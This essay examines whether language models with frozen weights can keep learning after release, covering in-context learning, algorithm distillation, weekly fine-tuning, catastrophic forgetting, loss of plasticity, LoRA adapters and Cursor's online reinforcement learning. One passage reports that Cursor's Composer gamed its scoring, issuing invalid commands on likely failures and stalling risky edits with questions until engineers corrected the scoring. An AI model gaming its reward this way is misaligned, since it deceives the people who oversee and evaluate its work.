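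The frozen step size limits what the layer can learn. A step of 0.2 gives exactly the right slope for inputs 1 and 2, but not for the examples (2, 4) and (4, 8), which follow the same rule, y = 2x. For these, the layer computes a slope of 0.2 × (2×4 + 4×8) = 8, so for an input of 3 it answers 24 instead of 6. The layer's learning algorithm is tuned to the data it was trained on, and the layer can't retune it.

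It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models. The construction uses linear attention, which omits the softmax that ordinary transformers use to turn matches into proportions. When von Oswald and colleagues restored the softmax, one attention head could not match gradient descent, but two heads came closer by roughly cancelling the error. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) similarly objects that explanations of this kind rely on simplified attention, linear regression and tokens that already pair x with y. Von Oswald and colleagues did find that a two-layer network could learn to assemble the pairs itself, but they expected their results to explain only a limited part of what happens in larger models.

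The number of layers also matters, because in these experiments each layer acted like about one step of an improved version of gradient descent. If the larger Olmo 3 worked the same way, its 64 layers would allow a few dozen steps in each pass. That would be plenty for fitting a line, but far fewer than the millions of updates Byrnes has in mind.

### A weight change that never happens

A second result applies to a much wider range of networks. In a transformer, each attention layer passes its output to a feedforward network, which first multiplies it by a weight matrix W. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that adding context has exactly the same effect on the output as removing the context and changing W.

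The simplest case has one number in place of each list. Suppose that for some query the attention layer outputs 2 without the context and 3 with it, and that W is 4. With the context, the next value is 4 × 3 = 12. Without it, a weight of 6 would also give 12, because 6 × 2 = 12. So the context is worth a weight change of +2. In general, if A(x) is the attention output for the query x alone and A(C, x) is the output with context C, the smallest change that works is

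ΔW = W [A(C, x) − A(x)] A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

This is a rank-1 matrix, a grid of numbers produced by multiplying one column by one row. Other researchers have used deliberate rank-1 edits to alter facts stored in language models, so the similarity is suggestive. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position in the text and to later layers, and includes the normalisation steps that real transformers use.

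The computer never calculates ΔW. The real weights don't change, and the equivalence lasts only as long as the context does. The change also depends on the query. Suppose that for a second query in the example, the attention layer outputs 1 without the context and 3 with it. Matching 4 × 3 = 12 without the context now requires a weight of 12, a change of +8 instead of +2. In general, no single new set of weights is equivalent to the context, whereas a model trained overnight on Monday's drafts would use the same θ′ for every question on Tuesday.

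Dherin and colleagues point out that the equivalence also holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of a network before training. It therefore holds even for a network that produces gibberish, so it can't be evidence that a network learns anything useful from its context. Their evidence for useful learning comes from experiments on linear regression tasks. The implied changes to a pretrained transformer's weights pointed in much the same direction as the changes from real training on the same examples, and reduced the error in a similar way.

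They also tried to make the change last, using a one-layer transformer doing regression. For one fixed context, they computed ΔW for up to a hundred different queries and then found the single matrix that best fitted them all, which they call a thought patch. As the number of queries grew, the patched network came close to matching the original network with the context, even on queries outside the set. But anyone who saves such a patch and uses it later has updated the weights, so the reply no longer applies.

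### What scale adds, and Amodei's case

The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), gives people who expect scale to help some evidence that in-context learning improves with model size and isn't a fixed side effect of the architecture. The team compared models of different sizes, with and without worked examples in the prompt, and larger models benefited more from the examples. The weights stayed fixed between the examples and the answer. Pretraining scale had therefore improved something that happens after training, which the fifth step of the frozen-weights argument says the record cannot show.

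The result is narrower than it may sound. Examples can teach a model something new or show which part of its existing knowledge the user wants it to use, and Dherin and colleagues describe the choice between these two explanations as a central question in the field. A few translation examples probably do more to clarify the task than to teach translation. In the regression case, the examples must teach the model something new, because it can get the slope only from them. GPT-3's gains also lasted for only one prompt.

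In February 2026, Amodei argued that broad training before release and long contexts after it, both ordinary methods, may be sufficient if taken far enough. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of text (fan fiction, he thought) and generalised poorly, and that models began to generalise when OpenAI trained them on a wide sample of the internet. He sees reinforcement learning broadening in the same way, from maths contests to code and then to many other tasks.

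Patel asked why, if models can learn on the fly, companies spend so much building environments that teach them to use particular pieces of office software. Amodei replied that he couldn't speak for other companies, but that Anthropic's purpose was to get a model that generalises, not to cover every skill. The meta-learning experiments give his answer some support. Wang and colleagues' network learned about new slot machines because it had trained on thousands of different ones. A wider variety of training tasks could similarly produce a better F, one that handles more kinds of new experience.

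He places in-context learning somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning. He says a million tokens can amount to days of human learning, and that he would need days or weeks to read a million words. He imagines a model doing the job of Patel's video editor by operating a computer as a person does. It would first watch the earlier interviews, read what the audience said about them, go through the history of edits, and put questions to the staff. He sees reliable computer use as one of the real obstacles, and puts scores on OSWorld, a test of it, at 65 to 70%, up from about 15% some fifteen months earlier.

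Rereading the history is a better plan than leaving notes, because the model would have all five of Monday's drafts. It would have to work out the difference between a hedge and a tic again each time, which takes extra work, but it might do so just as well. It can't recover anything that was never recorded. A context that holds days of experience also doesn't cover six months of it, unless most of those months were repetition or a much longer context works as well as a short one.

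Amodei also argues from experience with Claude Code. He says that when he looks at complaints about it, the model's lack of a year's experience at the company isn't high on the list. This is some evidence, but it comes from the product's seller and concerns programming, and Patel had made nearly the same complaint about Claude Code eight months earlier. Amodei said that broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" for his country of geniuses. He didn't know for sure, but said they would at least get a large part of the way there. He guessed that a model would match the editor in one to three years, and called this a hunch, about 50/50.

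### Algorithm distillation

Most in-context learning starts from examples that somebody else supplies, but an assistant on the job would mostly have to learn from its own attempts. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) reports the experiment that bears most directly on whether a frozen transformer can do this.

The team first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved everything it did, from its first poor attempts to its final competent ones. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these records, with several past episodes in its context. They reasoned that the transformer could predict the actions in a record of improvement only if it could predict the improvement itself. Finally, they froze the transformer's weights and ran it on new tasks, where its context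 filled up with its own attempts.

In one of the environments, Dark Room, the agent starts in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid and must find a goal it can't see. It knows only its own position and gets a reward of 1 whenever it is on the goal. Each episode lasts 20 moves, after which the agent returns to the middle, but the goal stays in the same place. In a larger version, the agent is rewarded only once per episode. In another, it must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. This version has 6,561 possible tasks, fewer than 2,000 of which appeared in training. Another environment is a three-dimensional maze that the agent sees as images.

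The frozen transformer improved from one episode to the next in all of these. It usually needed fewer attempts than the algorithm it had imitated, although that algorithm ended up slightly better. A second transformer, trained only on records of expert play, failed to improve in most settings. When both started with a middling player's episodes in the context, the second stayed at about that level, while the first improved until it was close to optimal.

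The LessWrong post *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* gives an explanation that makes the result less impressive. In Dark Room, one successful episode reveals where the goal is, so the transformer needs only a rule of thumb, not a general method of learning from reward. If an earlier episode in the context ended with a reward, it goes to where that episode ended, and otherwise it wanders. On this account, the expert-trained transformer fails because its training records contained only successes, so nothing in training taught it to respond to a missing reward. The post says it would have been impressive if a transformer trained on Dark Room had then learned, in context, to collect keys and unlock boxes.

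This explanation is convincing for Dark Room, and one of Laskin and colleagues' findings fits it. The transformer needed two to four episodes of context to learn near-optimally, which is about enough to keep the last success in context. A reader of the post worked out that thousands of steps enter and leave the context over a long run, so by the end the transformer is relying on the one or two good episodes still there. It keeps its gains only because each success enters the context in time to guide the next attempt.

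The rule of thumb makes another test, with ten slot machines and a hundred pulls, harder to explain. During training, the rewards were on odd-numbered machines 95% of the time. In the test they were on even-numbered machines 95% of the time, and the transformer still did nearly as well as UCB, the algorithm whose records it had learned from. A transformer that had only learned to prefer odd numbers would have done badly. This one had learned something about trying machines and sticking with the ones that pay, which is a modest method of learning.

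The experiment does not answer Byrnes's challenge. He asks whether the transformer can improve beyond the end of the record, but the records ran until the original algorithm had converged, so the training data already included examples of mastery. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, also report that such transformers inherit the weaknesses of the algorithms they copy, mainly because those algorithms improve so gradually. Their remedy is to have the transformer also learn, in context, how the environment responds, so that it can simulate actions before choosing one and depart from the behaviour it was trained to imitate.

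### How long a trained learner keeps learning

The reply succeeds in principle. Even with the rule of thumb in Dark Room, a network does better because of its own experience, with no change to its weights, so the mechanism premise can't be true of all learning.

The reply is weaker as a forecast, because Cotter and Conwell's theorem guarantees only that suitable fixed weights exist, and a developer still has to find them by training. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) gives two conditions for a trained learner to come close to the best possible one: the network must be expressive enough, and the training procedure must be able to find the global optimum. Researchers have proved where that optimum lies for one layer of linear attention, but they have nothing comparable for a large language model. Most of such a model's training rewards it for predicting documents, and few documents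 record what a person does in the second month of a job.

The successful cases have also been short. Wang and colleagues trained and tested their network on episodes of a hundred pulls. Laskin and colleagues' transformer improved over many episodes but could draw only on the last few. They call this their main limitation, because most environments of interest have long episodes, and learning across several of them would require a model that handles longer sequences than theirs. To build an assistant that still improves in its sixth month by the same method, developers would need training records in which success in the sixth month depends on something that happened in the first. They would also need a network that can process the whole record during training, or retain what matters from it.

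## The reply that developers can update the weights after release

If an assistant in its sixth month of use needs to have learned from its first month, the developer could train it on data from that month. People who make this reply accept that no amount of pretraining will unfreeze the weights, and they can also accept that lasting improvement requires new weights. But they point out that developers freeze the weights on purpose and can stop whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

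### Why developers freeze the weights

Frozen weights are efficient to serve because users can share them. To produce each token, the hardware must read all of a model's weights, which take up 64 gigabytes in the larger Olmo 3. With batching, it can read them once and produce a token for each of fifty waiting users. If each user had a personal version of the model, the hardware would need to store and read fifty sets of weights, or 3.2 terabytes, to produce the same fifty tokens.

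With frozen weights, developers also have only one set to test. In an IBM article, Gabe Goodhart, who works on the company's open AI models, says static weights are how modern AI builds trust: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." A model that kept learning might behave differently for different users. The talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* says that many methods for evaluating models and getting them to behave as intended assume a single static model.

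Freezing also limits the damage from malicious feedback, because a lie one user tells the model doesn't change the weights everyone shares.

Amodei has suggested that freezing might be worth keeping for safety. He told the columnist Ross Douthat in February 2026 that fixed weights had made alignment easier, because millions of copies of an agent are in effect the same person. He said continual learning would bring new alignment problems, and he doubted that it was necessary. Leaving it out might be one way to make AI safe, he said, perhaps under an international treaty. He was sceptical about treaties but thought this one didn't seem "dead on arrival". How much such a treaty would sacrifice depends on whether broad training and long contexts are enough, as Amodei said that month they may be. If Patel is right instead, the treaty would rule out most of what makes an employee valuable.

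A developer could decide to accept all these costs and risks, but *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which Sutton co-wrote, gives a less voluntary reason for freezing. It says that developers confine learning to a training phase because deep networks adapt badly to changing data. If developers continue training a network on new data, that data usually has too large or too small an effect. The usual remedy is to discard the network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. On this account, developers could keep training a released model, but they freeze it because continued training works badly.

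### Fine-tuning every week, then every day

Greenblatt thinks the weakness is minor. In his comment at Dwarkesh Podcast, he says models are worse than people at self-verification and sample efficiency, but are improving at both. Self-verification has to stay accurate even when a model is being trained to score highly on its own judgement. Sample efficiency is how much a model learns from each attempt. An editor has to correct a human assistant's hedging only once or twice, whereas a model might need hundreds of corrections.

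He also thinks that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a modest amount of new material) with a bit of reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that a model could run the training itself. He guesses that nobody offers this as an easy feature because developers can make easier improvements elsewhere. When he wrote in mid-2025, he thought models usually failed at programming because they were confused or bad at acting on their own, and rarely because they couldn't learn on the job. Models have since become much better at long programming tasks, so this explanation is weaker now.

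Greenblatt doesn't expect AI to learn as efficiently as people any time soon. He estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and says training runs will soon use 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. If an AI could learn as much as a person from the same experience and computation, existing computers could make it vastly superhuman almost at once. He expects developers to compensate for inefficient learning by using far more data than any person sees and sharing the result among many copies.

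Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, commented on the same essay. In the scenario, developers fine-tune the model again every week and eventually every day, with more and more of the data coming from real work. He calls this early version "janky" and expects something more elegant to replace it. He sees a 50% chance of humanlike learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, mainly because he expects AI to speed up AI research.

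Under Kokotajlo's schedule, the weights change in steps:

θ_{k+1} = U(θ_k, D_k)

Here D_k is the data the developer gathers while version k is in use, and U is the training that turns version k into the next version. The frozen-weights argument applies to each version but not to the series of versions.

Kokotajlo made a second proposal in December 2025, in a comment on another essay by Patel, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He treats the whole developer, with all its deployed copies, as the learner. This collective could notice from its records that it lacks a skill its customers need, then build training environments for that skill, update the model and release the new version. Kokotajlo supposes that it would need 1,000 times as much data as a person but would have tens of thousands of copies collecting it. If a person learns a skill in 100 hours, the collective would need 100,000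 hours of data, which 20,000 copies could gather in five hours.

This reply works only for skills that thousands of copies can practise at once. Kokotajlo himself gives winning a war as an exception, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

### The dot on the slide

Patel's essay suggests that a lot of ordinary work falls under the same exception. He describes a dinner where a biologist said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and "we could easily train for that".

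Patel thinks this misses why people are useful. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so the trained classifier would serve one laboratory and one small task, and the next task would need another training pipeline. Building them all would cost more than it saved. Someone can tell a person what she got wrong, or she can work it out herself, and she can then generalise.

Suppose a technician needs 100 hours to learn this laboratory's slides. A single model that needs 1,000 times as many would take more than eleven years, working day and night. The 20,000 copies elsewhere can help only as far as other laboratories' slides resemble these. They might help a good deal, since a model that had seen macrophages from thousands of laboratories would probably need far less practice on slides from a new one. Patel would have to show that little carries over between laboratories, which the dinner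 story doesn't do.

He does consider the objection that teaching a skill once, in training, is more efficient than teaching it again for every company. He accepts this for common tools like browsers, but says people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to the company. He also expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot from their work, but the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed.

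Some of what customers want a model to learn can't go into shared weights anyway. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin, co-founder of Engram, says that much of it is private, and that one customer's way of doing a task may conflict with another's. If one editor wants a speaker's hedges kept and another wants them cut, a model with one set of weights for both would still need something in its context to show which editor it was working for.

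The blog post *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* objects to the simplest version of the schedule, in which Anthropic would collect successful Claude Code sessions and train a new model on them every month. The post predicts that this would produce very powerful programming agents that still can't take over whole jobs. It argues that monthly training improves a model's general understanding of the world, but the model's grasp of its present situation exists only in the KV cache.

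That distinction is less firm than it sounds, because a developer could also train a model on the records of one particular situation. But the post is right that retraining more often wouldn't be enough. If Anthropic retrained every hour on everyone's sessions, the editor's five drafts would still be a tiny fraction of the data. She needs a model that can learn specifically from her few drafts without getting worse at everything else.

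### Overwriting

Training a model on something new can make it worse at everything else, which is called catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer, researchers first saw this in toy networks more than 35 years ago, and it is just as hard to avoid in modern language models. An example with two weights is enough to show how it happens.

Suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights equal to 1, and has learned to answer 2 for the input (1, 1). The new material requires it to answer 3 for the input (1, 0).

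1. The network answers 1, which is too low by 2.
2. The second input is 0, so only w₁ affects the answer. Training raises w₁ from 1 to 3, and the new answer is right.
3. The old input (1, 1) now gives 3 + 1 = 4, when the right answer is still 2.

The network could get both answers right with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1. But training on the new example alone can't produce those weights, because the error on that example doesn't depend on w₂.

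IBM's article groups the remedies into three strategies, and each of them can be tried on the example.

| Strategy | What the developer does | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Mixes old examples, or imitations of them, with the new ones | The weights reach 3 and −1, and both answers are right |
| Regularisation | Penalises changes to weights that mattered before | If the penalty is as strong as the push to learn, w₁ stops at 2 and both answers are wrong by 1 |
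| Dynamic architecture | Adds new weights for the new material | A third weight of 2, active only on the new task, makes both answers right |

Replay requires the old data, or a good substitute, and enough computing power to train on it again. Regularisation limits new learning to preserve old learning. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known example from DeepMind in 2017, slows changes to the weights that earlier tasks relied on most. Adding weights makes the model larger and requires a way to identify the current task.

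### Networks that stop learning

Even if a developer didn't mind forgetting, a network that trains for long enough on changing data would still become worse at learning anything new. Dohare and colleagues named this problem loss of plasticity.

They demonstrated it with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Each task was to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses, and a network worked through one pair after another. For each pair, it trained on 1,200 images and was tested on 200 others. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a fall in the scores meant that the network was learning less well. Early on, networks scored up to 88%. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse.

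A simulated ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning did even worse. It improved for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. This happened even when the floor's friction stayed constant, so the training itself had ruined the ant's ability to learn. The algorithm was PPO, which developers have also used to train language models from human feedback.

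In both experiments, many of the network's units went dormant. A typical unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. If training pushes the total below zero for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its incoming weights then make no difference to the error, so training doesn't change them and the unit stays dormant.

The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, occasionally resets the units that contribute least. After each step, it updates a running score for every unit:

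u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × (sum of the sizes of the unit's outgoing weights)

Here h is the unit's output. A low-scoring unit gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights are set to zero, so it has no effect on the network's answers until training changes them. Resets are rare; in one experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates. With these resets, networks kept their ability to learn through 5,000 ImageNet tasks. A simple penalty on large weights also worked well on those tasks.

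Nobody has shown that large language models lose plasticity in the same way. Dohare and colleagues say that a systematic study would be too expensive, since each training run costs millions of dollars. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, larger networks still lost plasticity, though less than smaller ones. The results are a good reason not to assume that a developer can keep fine-tuning the same weights for years. They are weaker evidence for a new kind of barrier, because a modest change to the training algorithm fixed the problem, at least in small networks.

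### Turning a document into weights

Several recent methods avoid most of the forgetting by leaving the original weights alone and storing what is new in a small add-on. The usual add-on is a LoRA adapter. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + αBA

where B is a tall, thin matrix, A is a short, wide one, and α sets the strength. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter, in which B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, contains only about 65,500. This also makes personal weights far cheaper to serve, since users can share W and need only their own A and B.

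Training even a small adapter normally takes a while. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network to produce the adapter in a single pass. They started from a slower method called context distillation, which uses the same model as teacher and student. The teacher has a document c in its context and the student doesn't. Training adjusts the student's weights θ_c until it answers questions x about the document as the teacher does:

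minimise KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θc(y | x) )

KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and it is zero when they match. In the editor's case, c would be Monday's drafts and corrections, and the student would be the assistant on Tuesday, with an empty context.

Charakorn and colleagues trained their second network, which has 309 million weights, on a large collection of documents and questions. The network takes the frozen model's activations on a document and, in less than a second, outputs an adapter that does roughly what context distillation would have done. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the model with the adapter and no text in its context achieved 82.5% of the score it got with the text.

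In another test, the model had to recall a four-digit number from a long, irrelevant document. The adapter network had trained on passages of at most 256 tokens for this test, but recall was almost perfect for documents of up to about 40,000 tokens, well beyond the base model's context window of 8,000. The base model needed over 12 gigabytes of extra memory for a 128,000-token document, but less than 50 megabytes with the adapter.

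The method is limited, though, because the student is trained to match what the same model would say with the document in its context. A perfect adapter would make in-context learning permanent and take little compute, but the learning would be no better. This might be enough for the editor, whose assistant had already worked out the difference between a hedge and a tic by the fifth draft. It wouldn't satisfy Byrnes, because a model that can't learn linear algebra from a textbook in its context won't learn it from an adapter that imitates having the textbook there.

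The adapters also grow as they cover more text. For long documents, Charakorn and colleagues' method divides the text into chunks of up to about 8,000 tokens, and each chunk adds 8 to the adapter's rank. A million tokens of experience would produce a rank of about 1,000, so the adapter would no longer be small. The method also has no means of making later documents easier to learn than earlier ones. *Latent Merger* (2026) tries to combine adapters for separate documents within a fixed limit on rank.

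*Internalizer* (2026) scales the idea up, producing adapters for a DeepSeek model with 284 billion weights, twenty times larger than any earlier target. With an adapter made from a document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted the document's next token correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than without the adapter. This tests recitation, and the team had not yet measured whether the adapters help with real tasks. *vSFT* (2026) applies the approach to feedback. Its second network repeatedly turns a supervisor's spoken or written comments into changes to an agent's weights while the agent is in use. This is close to what Patel asked for in the example of the biologist's slides, where someone explains a mistake in words and the model improves.

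### Models that sleep

Google has tried a more thorough redesign, in which different parts of the model learn at different speeds. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) presents it as a way to reduce or even avoid catastrophic forgetting. Fast-changing parts of the network handle the immediate context, and slower parts learn lasting patterns. Transformer describes a similar division in the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex learns gradually. Google's prototype, Hope, did better than a standard transformer on tests of language modelling and common sense. Goodhart told IBM that the results don't solve forgetting, but suggest that spreading updates over several timescales reduces it.

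Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, added a routine for moving knowledge from the fast parts to the slow ones. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains how it works. While awake, the model stores new information from its input in its fast parts. It then stops taking input and sleeps in two stages. In the first, it activates some unused weights, trains them to reproduce what the fast parts hold, and clears the fast parts for reuse. In the second, called dreaming, it generates artificial examples that mix different subjects, keeps the most useful, and trains on those.

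When Google's researchers taught the model one unfamiliar language after another, its performance on the earlier languages barely fell, while ordinary fine-tuning and in-context learning both led to forgetting. The model also learned facts from passages of text better than it did with fine-tuning. These are Google's own results, and learning a few languages in a row is a much smaller test than six months of work. But the method directly targets forgetting, which is what makes daily fine-tuning risky.

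In other methods, the model contributes to its own training. The Rio Times describes SEAL, a 2025 system by Adam Zweiger and colleagues in which a model writes its own training data and then trains on it. In the preprint *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a 27-billion-weight model raised its own maths score by 6.6 points. The newspaper reports that three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. If this holds up, it is a problem for the frozen-weights argument, because it would mean that larger models are better at changing their own weights. But this is one unreplicated experiment with one family of models, so it is only weak evidence so far.

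### Products that learn from their users

Cursor, a company that makes a programming editor, already updates weights from use. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how they train it on which suggestions people accept. In a simplified version, the model scores 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

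0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The training needs fresh data from the current version, so Cursor releases each new version to users and collects their responses, which takes an hour and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted 28% more of those it made.

By March 2026, Cursor was doing something similar with Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release an improved version as often as every five hours. Each round uses billions of tokens of user interactions, and the team checks every new version for lost abilities before releasing it. In a comparison on real users, the updates increased the share of edits that stayed in people's code by 2.28%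 and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. These gains, measured by the company itself, are small, but they come from real work after release and carry over into each new version.

Composer also illustrates Greenblatt's worry about self-verification. The team had been discarding attempts in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed both problems and corrected the scoring, so for now people are doing some of the verification that the model can't.

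Cursor's system puts Kokotajlo's first proposal into practice, with more frequent updates than he imagined, and shows that a working product's weights can be updated often. It doesn't give Patel what he wants, because every Composer user gets the same update. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations.

Engram is trying to build those versions. It trains a separate adapter for each team on that team's documents and conversations, and names Notion, Microsoft and Harvey as partners. Its other co-founder, Dan Biderman, says this can cut the number of tokens a model has to process a hundredfold, because the model no longer rereads the same files. He gave no measurements in the interview, and he says deciding what belongs in the weights and what belongs outside them is an unsolved problem. Engram needs access to a model's weights, so it works most easily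 with openly available models. Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, also works with such models and, according to Inc. Russia, retrains them automatically on feedback from its customers' products.

The largest developers have been slower, at least in public. Amodei told Douthat in February 2026 that deployed agents had a fixed set of weights and didn't learn continuously. Google Research (2026) presented Google's sleep method in October, and a month later Search Engine Journal was still discussing what would happen if the design shipped. By December 2026, there was no public sign that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was updating a released model's weights from one user's experience. They continued to train new versions in advance and release them to everybody.

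Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Patel was more cautious. He expected some developer to release a product it called continual learning that year, but thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. Lin says the breakthrough will be an AI intern that people can teach and that gets better over time, and that "everybody's waiting to see that".

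## Whether past barriers were only about what a trained model could compute

People expect developers to build Lin's teachable intern soon partly because language models have already overcome several barriers that critics thought permanent. Those who make the frozen-weights argument begin by setting that record aside, saying that the earlier barriers all concerned which function a trained network computes. This historical claim fits some of the barriers much better than others.

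### John, Mary and common sense

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were unsuitable as models of the human mind, partly because human abilities come in related groups, a property they called systematicity. For example, a person understands "John saw Mary" if and only if she also understands "Mary saw John" (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*). A system that builds sentences out of symbols by explicit rules is automatically systematic, because one rule covers both sentences, while a network might learn one sentence and not the other.

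*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents their argument as a dilemma. If a network has no mechanism for combining parts into wholes, it will fail to behave systematically. If it does have such a mechanism, it only implements a symbolic system, so the symbols explain its success.

Only half of the dilemma fits the first step. The prediction that a network will fail on "Mary saw John" is about the function it computes, so a better network could refute it. The other half, that a successful network merely implements symbols, is a claim about why the network succeeds, which no output could refute. Some critics also made a weaker claim than impossibility. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) accepts a 1990 proof by Paul Smolensky that networks can capture this kind of structure, and argues only that they don't capture it easily.

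Networks have since become more systematic, which has lowered this barrier but not removed it. Scale was only part of the reason. According to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), new architectures alone didn't help, because networks trained on perfectly systematic data still failed to generalise systematically. The paper attributes the better performance of large language models to scale and to training that gives networks the right incentives and practice. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network using meta-learning and argued that it matched human systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that it struggled with rules even slightly different from those in its training data, and they consider the challenge unmet. *Whither symbols* describes the remaining gap as smaller than ever, and adds that people aren't perfectly systematic either, so a flawless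 network wouldn't be a good model of them.

Common sense fits the first step better. A critic who says that a network will never know what happens to a dropped glass is making a prediction about its answers, which pretraining on more text can change. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel lists general understanding among the bottlenecks that developers have already solved, along with reasoning and few-shot learning, which improved with model size in the GPT-3 tests. Kokotajlo, commenting on that essay, credits pretraining with common-sense understanding of the world. He suggests that reinforcement learning in enough varied environments might similarly produce agency, so that agents can work out an unfamiliar situation as they go and keep notes on it.

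The reasoning barrier did not fall the way the common-sense barrier did, which makes Lambert's view that further scaling alone will bring continual learning look less reasonable.

### Five cards and a list of swaps

Suppose five cards lie in a row, A to E, and you swap the cards in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. The row goes from ABCDE to CBADE, then CBEDA, then CDEBA, so card E ends up third. If you make the same swaps in reverse order, E ends up first. A person with the cards in front of her can follow a list of swaps of any length, because each swap is easy and the row records the result.

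Suppose a transformer has to name E's final position immediately after reading the list. Each layer works on all the tokens at once but can use only what earlier layers produced, so the number of layers limits how many steps can depend on one another. The network could combine neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then combine those in pairs, and so on, so it doesn't need a layer for every swap. A thousand swaps would take about ten rounds of this, and two thousand about eleven. But the number of layers is fixed, so some lists are too long for this method.

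A cleverer method probably doesn't exist. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill of New York University and Ashish Sabharwal of the Allen Institute for AI proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering in one pass, can solve only problems in a class called TC0, provided the precision of its numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input. TC0 contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve when the number of gates is at most polynomial in the input length. Each gate computes AND, OR or NOT, or checks whether at least k of its inputs are on.

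Such circuits can handle some long lists easily. If a light starts off and a thousand instructions each say to flip the switch or leave it alone, a circuit can tell whether the light ends up on by checking whether the number of flips is odd, since their order doesn't matter. Order does matter when rearranging cards, and with five or more cards the problem is among the hardest in NC1, a class that contains TC0 and whose circuits may get deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. If a TC0 circuit could track five cards through every list, TC0 could solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same.

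Most researchers believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that we don't even know whether TC0 is smaller than the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time.

The card problem can also arise in many useful tasks. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) show in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that following chess moves (in one common notation), evaluating computer code and tracking who has which coin in a story can all contain it. They also trained several kinds of network on closely related puzzles. The transformers needed more layers to reach 90% accuracy as the sequences got longer. This happened even on a puzzle that TC0 circuits can solve, so training may fail to find a shallow method even where one exists. A recurrent network needed only one layer at every length.

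### A limit for every value of θ

Merrill and Sabharwal's limit applies to every possible setting of the weights. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no weights that pretraining could choose would let a given transformer follow five cards through lists of every length in a single pass. Someone could have said in 2022 that no amount of pretraining would supply this ability, and that claim would have been about as well founded as the same claim about continual learning is today. The claim about frozen weights has the advantage that it follows from what "frozen" means and needs no unproved conjecture.

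The limit concerned how developers train models as well as what a trained model could compute. Merrill and Sabharwal explain that transformers end up in TC0 because their designers made them highly parallel, which makes training at massive scale practical. They expected any massively scaled-up model, transformer or not, to have similar limits. But the limit wasn't a strict consequence of training this way. Merrill and colleagues later modified another parallel architecture so that one layer could follow the cards, though they left open whether it would be practical in a large language model.

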